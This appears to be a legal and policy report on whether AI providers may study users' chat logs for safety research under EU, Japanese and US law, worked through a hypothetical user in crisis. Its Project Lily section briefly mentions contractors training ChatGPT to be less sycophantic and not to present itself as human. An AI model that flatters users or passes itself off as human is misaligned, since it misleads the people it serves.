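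Only the last three factors had a detectable effect. Collecting data without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymising the data lowered it by 1.4. Studying AI's risks to society was rated no more appropriate than personalising advertising, and university researchers were rated no better than insurance companies.

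These results offer limited support for consent. Telling users about the collection scored about as well as asking them, so the survey doesn't show that people value a choice more than a notice. The scenarios also didn't specify whether users who were asked had agreed. Even with all three safeguards in place, the estimated rating for sharing in the study's reference scenario was only 41, below the neutral midpoint. Every scenario involved an outside recipient, so reactions to an in-house study might differ.

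A provider cannot reliably guess what a user would have answered if asked. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine AI models could predict the privacy choices of 1,000 real people from their background, experience and stated attitudes. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who worry about privacy may still share their data.

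### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. Leaked documents showed that the contractors were training it to be less sycophantic (less likely to flatter and agree with users) and not to present itself as human. Both aims are relevant to safety, although the project's general purpose was to improve the product.

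The contractors did not see usernames. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information before they read the chats, but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that reviewers could also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. For the vet in Valbrune, such a summary could restore some of the context that redaction had removed.

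The news site 404 Media, which broke the story, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Two days later, two users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent.

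A help page may support a defence based on notice in the United States, but it cannot create consent under the GDPR. If OpenAI relies on legitimate interest instead, it still has to inform people when it collects their data, as the Court held in EDPS v SRB.

### The providers' current settings

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT trains on users' conversations unless they opt out. It does not mention human readers, but a separate OpenAI help page about consumer data does. The table compares the main controls on personal accounts.

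| Provider and setting | What turning it off stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model improvement | Training on new conversations, and human access to improve models | Human access for abuse and security investigations, support and legal matters |
| Google: Keep activity | Training on future chats, and human review to improve services | Human review to protect Google, its users and the public |
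| Anthropic: model training | Training on new chats, and future training on stored ones | Use of conversations flagged for safety review |

At all three companies, rating or reporting an answer may send the surrounding conversation to the company for improvement work, even when the setting is off.

None of these settings lets users decide separately about safety research. Since the woman has opted out, none of OpenAI's remaining reasons for human access clearly covers the crisis study. But on the same help page, OpenAI says it may send selected content to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes". It doesn't say whether opting out prevents this, so a careful reader could not tell whether someone might read the woman's conversation.

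Google says that in Europe it relies on legitimate interest to improve its services and conduct research, and on consent for features such as Memory and for using audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve services. If the woman spoke to Gemini, Google would need her consent to use the recording to improve its services, but could use the transcript under legitimate interest while her Keep activity setting was on.

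Anthropic also recruits volunteers for studies and interviews. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes a term that allows the company to combine volunteers' answers with their other account data for aggregated analysis. Volunteers therefore need to know that taking part may also involve that account data.

### Do volunteers give a misleading picture?

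People who misuse a chatbot have good reason to keep researchers away from their conversations. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 users are misusers, and that 60% of ordinary users opt in to research but only 5% of misusers do. The sample then contains 599,400 ordinary users and 50 misusers:

50 ÷ (599,400 + 50) ≈ 0.008%

The true rate is 0.1%, so the study underestimates misuse by a factor of about twelve. Recruiting more people at the same opt-in rates would not reduce this error, because it comes from who agrees.

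Researchers can correct the figure if they know the opt-in rates. Dividing the 50 misusers who opted in by their opt-in rate of 5% gives the true number, 1,000. If researchers wrongly assumed a rate of 10%, they would estimate only 500. To learn the real rate, they need some information about people who did not opt in, perhaps from a small audit or a group-level count.

Many safety questions can be answered without knowing how common a behaviour is. Conversations from fifty misusers may be enough to reveal a new method of fraud, and a team can compare two models' answers to the same volunteers' prompts. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed them to be used for model improvement, and still predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour. Their result does not show that rates of misbehaviour were the same among people who had opted out.

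Abuse monitoring also does not depend on volunteers, so a provider can look for misusers without including everyone in a research study. This argument is weaker for people in crisis, who have broken no rules. They may opt in less often than others because their chats are more private, or more often because they want to help, and researchers cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

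Access to every log doesn't guarantee a reliable picture of AI use either. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the researcher Anka Reuel objects that no independent source can corroborate the usage data AI companies choose to publish. Surveys have gaps too. Participants in Tran and colleagues' survey reported much less sexual roleplay and creative work than studies of actual logs had found.

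Under the GDPR, silence is not consent, even if a sample made up only of volunteers would be biased. That bias may help a provider argue that it needs conversations from people who did not volunteer, and showing such a need is one of the conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The provider would first have to explain why it could not answer its question with volunteers, statistical correction or a small audit.

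## Analysis without consent

Under the GDPR, a provider that doesn't have the woman's consent may still be able to study her conversation, but only if the study is compatible with the purpose for which the provider collected the text and the provider also has a legal ground other than consent. Japan's act deals mainly with changes of purpose. In the United States, much depends on what the provider promised.

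### Using a conversation for a new purpose

The provider collected the woman's message to answer it, and purpose limitation bars the provider from using it for an incompatible purpose. The simplest way to comply is to name the research before she types anything. A controller can collect data for several purposes at once, and the EDPB treats research named at collection as one of the original purposes. But the stated purpose has to be specific. OpenAI's European policy groups research with product development and model training, so a user could argue that OpenAI never told her about a study of people in crisis.

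If research was not among the original purposes, the provider would normally have to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The provider would consider how closely the research is linked to the original purposes, the context in which the user gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the research could affect the user, and what safeguards are in place.

Scientific research is exempt from this test. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the data's original purpose, provided that the controller adopts safeguards such as pseudonymisation. According to the EDPB, preparatory work such as finding, filtering and grouping the relevant data can also count as research if it has a clear scientific aim. A crisis study depends on this point because it begins with a search for relevant chats.

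The presumption does not apply in reverse, so a provider that collects data for research and later wants to use them for marketing has to apply the full test.

The presumption doesn't supply a legal ground either. Recital 50, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the GDPR, suggests that a compatible new use needs no separate ground. The EDPB reads it more strictly and expects the controller to check that the original ground also suits the research. Legitimate interest often will, but a controller that relied on consent or a legal obligation may need a new ground. OpenAI doesn't need a crisis study to perform the contract under which it answers prompts, so the study needs its own ground.

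### What counts as scientific research

A company can't qualify for the exemption just by calling a project "research". The EDPB's draft Guidelines 1/2026 list six factors that indicate genuine research, though the final wording may differ.

The table applies the factors to three invented projects, all of which use conversations like the woman's:

- **An internal study.** The safety team measures how the chatbot answers people who have stopped their medication. It reports the results to colleagues, who adjust the model.
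- **A published paper.** The team studies the same question with a university psychologist. An ethics board reviews the plan, and the results appear in a peer-reviewed journal.
- **A product test.** Engineers compare two styles of reply to see which one keeps distressed users chatting for longer.

| Factor | Internal study | Published paper | Product test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Yes, if the team writes a research plan | Yes | Perhaps, since a comparison can be rigorous |
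| Adherence to ethical standards | Doubtful without a review | Yes | Unlikely |
| Verifiable results, open to criticism and shared with others | No, unless the company will share them later | Yes, even if the chats stay private | No |
| Qualified researchers who choose their questions and methods and are free to publish | Depends on how much managers interfere | Yes, unless the provider can veto publication | No |
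| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Partly | Yes, even if the provider also benefits | No |
| Potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in a new way | Probably | Yes | Unlikely |

If a project meets all six factors, the controller can presume that it is scientific research. If it misses some, the controller has to show why the project should still qualify, and meeting more of the factors makes that case stronger.

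The EDPB gives an example at each end of this range. An AI start-up studies bias in generative models with a university faculty, obtains outside funding and ethical approval, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even if the start-up also profits from the results. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing is not doing research, because it does not share its findings and serves only its own commercial interest.

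The internal study falls between these examples. A provider could strengthen its case by committing in advance to an ethics review and to publication, and could still withhold trade secrets. Independence is harder to demonstrate. The EDPB accepts that researchers employed by a company can be independent, but they must be free to publish what they find. A provider might prefer not to publish a finding that its chatbot often fails people in crisis. Williams and colleagues published both the successes and the failures of their method for predicting model behaviour, which counts in their favour on this factor.

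The product test would have to pass the ordinary compatibility test, and probably wouldn't. Answering a message is somewhat related to improving later answers, but the message contains health data, the woman wrote it in what felt like a private exchange, and keeping her chatting for longer might harm her.

### Is there a legitimate interest?

The most likely legal ground for the study is legitimate interest. The EDPB wrote the main guidance on using this ground for AI, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), at the request of the Irish data-protection authority. France's CNIL gives more practical advice in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). Both documents mainly cover building and running AI systems rather than studying conversations, but the three-step legal test is the same.

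The first step is to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a system to detect fraud, and the CNIL lists scientific research and product improvement. The interest can be commercial. The more precisely the provider defines it, the more weight it carries later. The CNIL considers "providing new services to its users" too broad, and "making AI safer" is too broad as well. "Finding out how often our chatbot fails to suggest help to someone who hints at self-harm" is much better, and most safety teams could state their aim that clearly.

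### Is the study necessary?

Next, the provider has to show that the study can achieve its aim and that no less intrusive method would do. Whether a less intrusive method would do depends on what the team wants to know. Researchers could write test prompts or use conversations from volunteers to find out whether the chatbot recognises the danger of suddenly stopping lithium. But they need real conversations to measure how often it fails real users, and volunteers may not be typical.

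Sources differ on how well an alternative must work to rule out analysis without consent. The EDPB's opinion refers to methods that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but one of its footnotes cites a stricter view from *Huber*, a 2008 case about a central register of foreign residents in Germany. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice, argued in that case that an alternative need only "perform adequately". On that view, a somewhat less accurate study of volunteers could rule out a study of everyone. Providers would favour the EDPB's wording. Either side could cite Williams and colleagues, whose method worked with only the conversations of users who allowed their use, but worked less well on a public dataset.

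The provider must also limit the amount of data. Suppose the team wants to estimate the chatbot's failure rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. Even in the least favourable case, a failure rate of one half, a random sample of this size is enough:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,067 messages

To find about a thousand conversations from people in crisis, the detector from the earlier example has to scan about 2.2 million messages. It will also flag about 21,500 messages that contain no signs of suicidal thinking, which a person or a second program then has to sort out. The team could justify reading about a thousand of these conversations, but not every one the provider holds. It would have more trouble defending the scan, which affects many more people. Its best argument would be that software reads most of the messages and keeps nothing about the people it rules out.

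### Whose interests weigh more?

The last step is to weigh the provider's interest against the woman's. Several points favour the study. The EDPB says that genuine scientific research can often carry significant weight because it benefits society. The CNIL also gives more weight to an interest that the public shares, and people in crisis would share the provider's interest in better answers. The team doesn't intend to contact the woman or restrict her account, so the study should have no direct consequences for her unless someone leaks the data or recognises her.

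On the other side, she is vulnerable and her message is about her health. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate data collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. This could do serious harm when people consult a chatbot about suicide, because someone who expects a stranger to read her words may not ask for help at all.

The outcome then depends largely on what the user could reasonably expect when she wrote the message. If the provider never mentioned research, that weakens its case. A notice that mentions research helps but isn't decisive, because the EDPB doesn't accept that people expect something merely because a privacy policy mentions it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data from its other services and from outside websites, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing on that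 scale when users could not reasonably expect it.

One of the CNIL's examples closely resembles the planned study. An online coaching platform wants to train a chatbot on clients' conversations with their coaches. The CNIL concludes that the platform needs consent, because clients expect confidentiality given what they may reveal. A provider could answer that the woman knew she was writing to a machine, and that a study of the answers doesn't put her words into a model. Both differences are real, but neither makes the conversation less private, and she may find a human reader more intrusive than a training run.

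Extra safeguards can tip the balance, but they have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Removing the woman's name may therefore earn the provider little credit, since the law already requires researchers to use pseudonymised data wherever these are good enough. The EDPB and the CNIL suggest measures that would count for more:

- an opt-out that users can exercise in advance and without giving reasons
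- a waiting period between collecting the data and using them
- deletion on request, even when the GDPR doesn't require it
- review by an ethics committee
- publication of the provider's assessment of the privacy risks.

The six weeks between the conversation and the study could serve as a waiting period only if the woman knew about the study and could object during that time. Excluding everyone who had switched off model training, as Williams and colleagues did, would be another strong safeguard and would keep her conversation out of the study.

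The provider therefore has a reasonable case for claiming legitimate interest if it told users about the study prominently beforehand, offered a separate research opt-out, used a limited sample and kept the conversations away from product teams. If it first mentioned research after the user wrote her message, her interests would probably prevail. Even if the claim succeeds, the provider also needs one of the GDPR's specific exceptions to use health data.

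### If the woman objects

When a provider relies on legitimate interest, users have a right to object under Article 21. The woman would have to give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the provider would then have to stop using her data unless it could show compelling grounds that override her interests. The EDPB's examples of such reasons include having a rare disease that makes someone recognisable and having a relative on the research team. Being the only vet in Valbrune would be a similar reason. If her explanation is brief, the provider may ask for more details, but it may not dismiss the objection for brevity alone.

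For scientific research, Article 21(6) allows a controller to refuse an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB doesn't confine this to public bodies, so a company can also refuse if its legitimate interest coincides with a public one. A provider could argue that a study of suicide prevention meets this condition.

It would still have to show that it strictly needs her data in particular. Removing one conversation from a sample of 1,067 would barely change the result, so a refusal would be hard to justify. A refusal would be easier to justify in a study of a few very unusual cases, where each conversation matters, or near the end of a study that follows changes over time.

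The right is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the study. A user who had only seen a general reference to "research" in a privacy policy would not know what to object to, or when. This is why the EDPB and the CNIL place so much value on an opt-out before the processing starts. The woman could then opt out without giving a reason, so she would not have to describe her illness again to the company she wants to stop from using that information.

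### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Three of its proposals are relevant to chat logs.

The first would make the definition of personal data depend explicitly on who holds the data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that information would not necessarily count as personal data just because it could be used to identify someone.

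The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would recognise the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. Controllers would still have to show that their use of data was necessary, pass the balancing test, and offer an unconditional right to object. A separate provision would allow some use of sensitive data in AI systems.

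The third proposal would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the Commission's text, which covers technological development and demonstration and allows a commercial aim. The work would have to contribute to knowledge or apply it in a new way, aim to benefit society, and meet ethical standards. These conditions match three of the EDPB's six factors but omit the other three, which are a methodical approach, verifiable results that researchers share, and independence. The last two are the hardest for an unpublished internal study to meet, so such a study would meet the Commission's definition much more easily.

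The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymisation. Companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, which also covers cookies and other matters.

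In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft compromise in which the member states explicitly opposed Article 88c. They later changed course, and the October text includes a version of Article 88c, now numbered 88bis.

The privacy group noyb attacked this version in *AI* (2026), and its leader, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls it "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb has three main objections. It argues that the phrase "in the context of AI" could cover almost any project with an AI component. It also argues that the article would create a presumption that a company's interest overrides the user's, including for people who were never its customers and for chats written decades ago. Finally, it says the safeguards mentioned in the article, such as the existing right to object, would apply anyway.

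Supporters see a more modest change. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, says the Commission's proposals do not fundamentally reverse policy and expects more legal certainty where companies have found the rules hard to apply. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both the AI article and the exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in training data. It also criticised an enforcement culture that, in its view, resists any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data. Ireland's foreign affairs and trade minister, Helen McEntee, defended the Council's position as simplifying the rules while maintaining high privacy standards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

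The two sides disagree mainly about whether a real balancing test would remain. The EDPB's opinion and the CNIL's guidance both accept that companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI, so an article that only confirmed this would change little. If noyb is right that the Council's text presumes the outcome of the test, users would lose the case-by-case weighing that protects them now. Rudl reports that the existing Article 6 would still be the legal basis, with a right to object, which suggests a less drastic effect than noyb describes, though he also calls that basis shaky.

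The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats lead the work, which two committees share. Wyber reports that their joint draft of June 2026 largely kept the Commission's definition of research, but that they have since proposed rival definitions. Salla's follows the OECD's broad approach to research and development. Kaljurand's would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the sentence about commercial aims.

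Some other members want to state explicitly that developing and testing AI can be research, and others that developing, training and optimising it cannot. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments to the package's GDPR and online-privacy rules, and with so many, the final compromise is hard to predict. Research organisations are lobbying too. In November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for a definition based on the nature and methods of the work, with requirements that include transparency and scientific independence. That would restore much of what the Commission's text leaves out.

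### What the Omnibus would change for safety research

The AI article is the most important part of the package for training, because a company could cite a specific provision when it trained a model on users' chats without asking them. The article applies less clearly to safety research. A study of how a chatbot answers people in crisis is arguably part of the "operation" of an AI system, and on noyb's reading it would certainly take place "in the context of AI". But the article covers the legal ground, not purpose limitation, so a provider would still need the research presumption or the ordinary compatibility test to study old conversations.

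The definition of research may therefore matter more to a safety team than the AI article. The internal study in the table would probably qualify under the Commission's version, but it might not under Kaljurand's, because the team works for the company whose product it is judging. An exclusion for AI development might not apply to a study that only measures an existing chatbot, but might apply to the same study once engineers used its results to adjust the model. That would be odd, because safety researchers look for dangerous flaws so that they can be fixed.

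The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, so the woman's pseudonymised conversation would stay under the GDPR as long as the provider could link it to her account. The Council also appears to have weakened the right to object that the Commission proposed. The Commission's version was unconditional, but according to noyb, the Council's article refers to the existing right, which requires her to give reasons.

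The Omnibus is not yet law, so a provider that studies conversations today has to follow the current GDPR.

### Japan: staying within the stated purpose

In Osaka, the team needs no further consent if the provider's published purposes covered research on the chatbot's safety when the woman wrote her message. Unlike the GDPR, the APPI has no general balancing test that could still stop the study.

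Suppose the policy mentioned only "providing and improving our services". The team could argue that studying the chatbot's answers improves the service, and the argument is fairly strong if the results feed into the next model. It is weaker for a general study of how people with bipolar disorder talk about medication, because the provider would learn more about its users than about its product.

A company can also change its stated purpose without consent if the new purpose is reasonably related to the old one, but it has to notify people or publish the change. For any other new purpose, it generally needs consent before using the data. The act makes exceptions, such as when a law requires the use, or when consent is difficult to obtain and the use is necessary to protect someone's life or improve public health. Universities and other academic institutions also have a research exception,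 but a company's product-development team ordinarily can't use it.

For an ordinary in-house safety study, turning the conversations into pseudonymously processed information is usually easier than relying on an exception, and it protects the woman better.

The July 2026 amendment will widen the exceptions, but providers have to follow the existing rules until the main changes take effect, by July 2028. The general idea, according to the PPC's January 2026 reform plan, is to drop the consent requirement where it protects people little. The plan covered uses that clearly don't go against a person's wishes, given how the company obtained the data, such as disclosures needed to fulfil a contract. It also proposed relaxing the exception for protecting life and public health, so that a company with another good reason for not asking for consent would no longer have to show that it was difficult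 to obtain.

The second change could help a crisis study, but the provider would still have to show that it needed the data to protect people or public health. A study that might improve future answers serves that aim less directly than calling an ambulance does. The provider would also need a good reason not to ask for consent, which is hard to find when it can reach every user through its own app. The exception for producing statistics matters mostly when a company shares data with others. The amendment also adds penalties, including surcharges for serious violations.

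### The United States: keeping promises

In Ohio, the provider doesn't need a legal ground to study the conversation, but it must comply with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something important enough to affect their choices. The Commission looks at the overall impression, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading settings page. The woman could claim that the provider promised to keep researchers out if its switch was labelled "Keep my chats private", but she could hardly do so if the label was "Use my chats for model training". Many real settings fall somewhere between these two.

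Even if the provider has broken no promise, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small in-house study with good security would be hard to challenge as unfair, since the woman might suffer no injury and the results might help other users. The case would be stronger if the provider passed poorly redacted conversations to contractors and one of them recognised her. She couldn't have avoided that harm if the provider had never told her that anyone might read her messages.

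Changing the terms after collecting data is riskier for the provider. In 2023, the Commission applied the principle from its *Gateway Learning* case to the genetic-testing company 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene. It alleged that the company had widened the range of third parties that could receive customers' data without properly notifying earlier customers or obtaining their consent. In February 2024, the Commission's staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive.

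This gives users in Ohio a weak form of purpose limitation. A provider can choose almost any purpose at the start, but it can't easily add one later for conversations it already holds. It can avoid this restriction by writing a very broad policy from the outset. A company that promises little therefore faces less legal risk than one that makes careful promises and breaks one, even if the second company treats its users better.

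### California's test of reasonable expectations

California comes closer to the European approach. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business may use personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose for which it collected it, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The state's regulations tie the original purpose to what a consumer would reasonably expect and list five things to consider:

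- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type, nature and amount of information
- where the information came from and how the business collected it
- how specific, prominent and clear the business's disclosures were
- how obvious it was to the consumer that contractors or other companies would be involved.

One of the regulations' examples is a communication app that asks for a user's contact list so that she can call someone. She would expect the app to use the list to connect the call. By the same reasoning, a person who asks a chatbot about her medication expects an answer. Whether she also expects a safety team to study the exchange depends largely on how clearly the provider told her.

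If the study falls outside the consumer's expectations, the provider can still argue that its purpose is compatible, because the law's list of accepted business purposes includes internal research for technological development and demonstration. The study would also have to be necessary and proportionate, so the provider must use as little information as it can and weigh the possible harm to consumers against its safeguards. If the provider can't meet these conditions, it needs consent.

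For a Californian in the woman's position, the internal study would probably meet the state's standard if the provider disclosed such research clearly, took a limited sample and removed direct identifiers. Using contractors would make the study harder to defend, because few users would guess that people at another company might read what they type. The woman in Ohio has none of these rights, although she may benefit if her provider writes a single national policy that meets California's standard.

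## Sensitive topics, children and people mentioned in chats

Legitimate interest alone can't justify studying the conversation of the woman in Lyon, however strong the provider's case, because her message contains health data. Safety researchers often meet this obstacle. The conversations they most need are the hardest to use lawfully, because people who hint at self-harm reveal something about their mental health, and people drawn to extremism reveal political or religious beliefs.

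### Which topics count as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The same rule covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Japan's APPI protects a different list of "special care-required" information. According to the law firm Miyake (三宅法律事務所), the list includes race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been a victim of crime. A Washington State law protects only health data, but defines them very broadly.

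| Topic of the chat | GDPR | APPI | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Health | A diagnosis or treatment, but not a mere hint | Mental health |
| Abuse at home | Health or sex life, if mentioned | Being a victim of crime | Injuries and treatment |
| Extremism | Political or religious beliefs | Creed | Not covered |

Conversations about abuse or extremism may also describe crimes. The EDPB notes that a private company needs explicit authorisation in law, or a decision by a data-protection authority, to use data about criminal offences. A user's consent doesn't replace that authorisation.

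### An exception as well as a legal ground

For sensitive data, the provider needs both a legal ground and one of the ten exceptions. Neither legitimate interest nor a contract with the user is an exception. In *NADA Austria and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice confirmed that courts must interpret the exceptions strictly.

Lawyers disagree about how the grounds and the exceptions fit together. In *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*, Korff (2024) argues that legitimate interest can support the use of sensitive data in only three situations: when a political, religious or similar non-profit body uses data about its members, when anyone uses data that a person has manifestly made public, and when a party to a legal claim uses the data it needs. None of these fits a private chat, so on Korff's reading a provider could never rely on legitimate interest to study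 a private chat that contains health data.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on research are more permissive. They allow a researcher to combine legitimate interest with an exception in EU or national research law, and cite the European Health Data Space Regulation, an EU law on sharing and reusing health data, as an example. This matters to companies because few have the official public tasks that universities can rely on.

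### With and without explicit consent

If a woman mentions her sister Claire's diagnosis in a chat and ticks a box to accept a study of conversations about health, the provider has a legal ground and an exception for everything she says about herself. Her consent can be broad or dynamic. But she can't consent for Claire, so the provider would have to remove the diagnosis or justify its use separately.

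Without her consent, most of the exceptions are easy to rule out. She has not made the conversation public, which would require deliberately opening it to everyone. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is incapable of consenting, and it might justify calling an ambulance but not running a study six weeks later. The exception for medical care requires a professional bound by secrecy.

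That leaves the exceptions for scientific research, public health and substantial public interest, all of which depend on EU or national law. The EDPB lists research provisions in several countries, including Denmark, Germany, France and Italy, but has not assessed them. The provisions differ considerably. Germany's data-protection act lets researchers, including private companies, use sensitive data without consent if the data is necessary for the research and the interest in using it substantially outweighs the person's interests. The French provision on the EDPB's list is meant for public research, so it is unlikely to cover a provider's in-house study.

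France has separate rules for health research in the public interest, under which researchers must follow one of the CNIL's standard methodologies or get its authorisation. France's national rules apply to people who live there even if the company is based elsewhere, so a provider can't avoid them by putting its European office in Dublin. For the woman in Lyon, the published study with a university psychologist might qualify as health research in the public interest, but the unpublished internal study probably wouldn't unless the Digital Omnibus changes the rules.

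### Health details that nobody asked for

In a passage that Korff quotes, the EDPB explains that the test is whether someone could objectively infer sensitive information from the data, regardless of whether the company wants that information or whether it is correct. The provider never asked about the woman's health and might argue that it runs a general chatbot with no interest in diagnoses, but the Court of Justice rejected this kind of argument in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*.

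The Court applied a similarly broad test in *Lindenapotheke* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024), which concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that a customer's name, address and order were health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. A probable link between a person and a medicine was enough, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. A court in Wiesbaden relied on this ruling in a case about online shopping baskets, according to PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR*. The Wiesbaden court rejected a data-protection authority's view that Article 9 applies only to companies that intend to reveal health details.

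*NADA Austria*, decided in July 2026, limits what counts as health data. Four athletes wanted Austria's anti-doping bodies to remove their names from published notices of bans. The Court of Justice held that a ban alone reveals nothing about an athlete's health, and that the name of the banned substance generally doesn't either. The substance's name can become health data when combined with other facts, such as that the athlete took it for a medical condition.

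By this reasoning, a student who asks a chatbot how lithium works reveals little. The woman writes that she was taking lithium and that her sister is bipolar "too", so her message contains health data under any interpretation. She also says that everyone would manage without her. This remark doesn't mention illness, but a reader could infer suicidal thoughts from it.

If software flags that remark as a sign of self-harm, the flag is also health data. The EDPB treats information that researchers derive about someone as new personal data, and gives the example of a researcher who diagnoses a psychological condition. Incorrect flags count too, so the false alarms in the earlier example would create health data about people who had written nothing about suicide.

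According to the EDPB's summary of the *Meta* ruling, one sensitive item makes a whole dataset sensitive if the company collected the data as a block and could not separate the items at the time of collection. A provider with a million unsorted conversations would therefore struggle to show that Article 9 applied to only some of them. Software could sort the chats as they arrive, but it would have to read all of them, including the sensitive ones, to do so.

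Taken literally, these rulings make it difficult to run a chatbot at all, because Article 9 has no exception for answering a question. The Court's press release on *Lindenapotheke* says that the pharmacist must ask for explicit consent, but the law firm HÄRTING points out in *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* that the Court had only been asked whether the orders contained health data. Korff argues that entering into a contract is effectively always explicit consent. A provider could similarly argue that a user who types her diagnosis to get advice has explicitly agreed to its use for that advice, but this argument doesn't cover using it in a study she has never heard of.

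### Volunteered health data in Japan

In Osaka, the strictest rule is that the provider needs consent to acquire special care-required information. In the PPC's view, the woman gave that consent by typing in her own diagnosis. A study within the provider's published purposes then needs no further exception in Osaka, though it would in Lyon.

Japan also treats hints differently. Under the PPC's guidelines, information that only suggests a sensitive fact, such as a record of buying religious books, is not itself sensitive. The woman's remark about everyone managing without her would therefore be ordinary personal information. A software label that describes her as suicidal is harder to classify, because Japanese lawyers disagree about whether a company "acquires" a sensitive fact by inferring it.

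The 2026 amendment permits acquiring sensitive data without consent for statistics and AI training, but only if the data are already public, which excludes private chats. It also confirms that hospitals can use the exception for academic research, as Ochiai (2026) explains in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*. A hospital psychiatrist could therefore have more freedom to study private chats containing sensitive data than the company that holds them.

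### Washington's health-data law

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects health data that HIPAA doesn't reach, including data held by apps and websites. It covers diagnoses, mental health and the use of prescribed medication, as well as health information that a company infers from other data. The Act defines "collect" to include keeping, inferring and otherwise processing data, so a study of stored conversations counts as collection.

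A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person requested. The provider needs the woman's message to answer her, but the crisis study isn't necessary for that, so it would have to ask her to opt in. Her acceptance of general terms of use would not count as consent. If the provider added research to its health-data policy after she wrote the message, it would need her consent before using the message for research.

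The Act exempts public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest if an independent ethics board approves, monitors and governs it. The study with the university psychologist could meet these conditions, but the internal study would need consent. Washington's exemption gives providers a strong reason to submit their research to outside review. *RCW 19.373.100*, the section on exemptions, also exempts identifiable information covered by the Common Rule.

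A separate exemption covers abuse monitoring to detect fraud, harassment and illegal activity, and the company has to prove that it qualifies. A company could use this exemption to investigate a scam network, but probably could not use it to study someone who hints at self-harm, because that person is not harassing or deceiving anyone.

Individuals can sue under the Act, as Privacy Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) explains, and the state's attorney general can also enforce it. Nevada has a similar law, but individuals can't sue under it. The Washington law protects the state's residents and anyone whose health data a company collects there. The Act counts storage as collection, so the woman in Ohio could argue that it protects her if the provider keeps her conversation on a server in Washington.

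### If the user is a child

Suppose a 14-year-old writes the same message. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, but countries may set the age as low as 13. France chose 15, and a younger child there must consent jointly with a parent. The age limit applies only if the provider relies on consent. A provider that relies on legitimate interest must give a child's interests particular weight, and it still needs an exception for health data.

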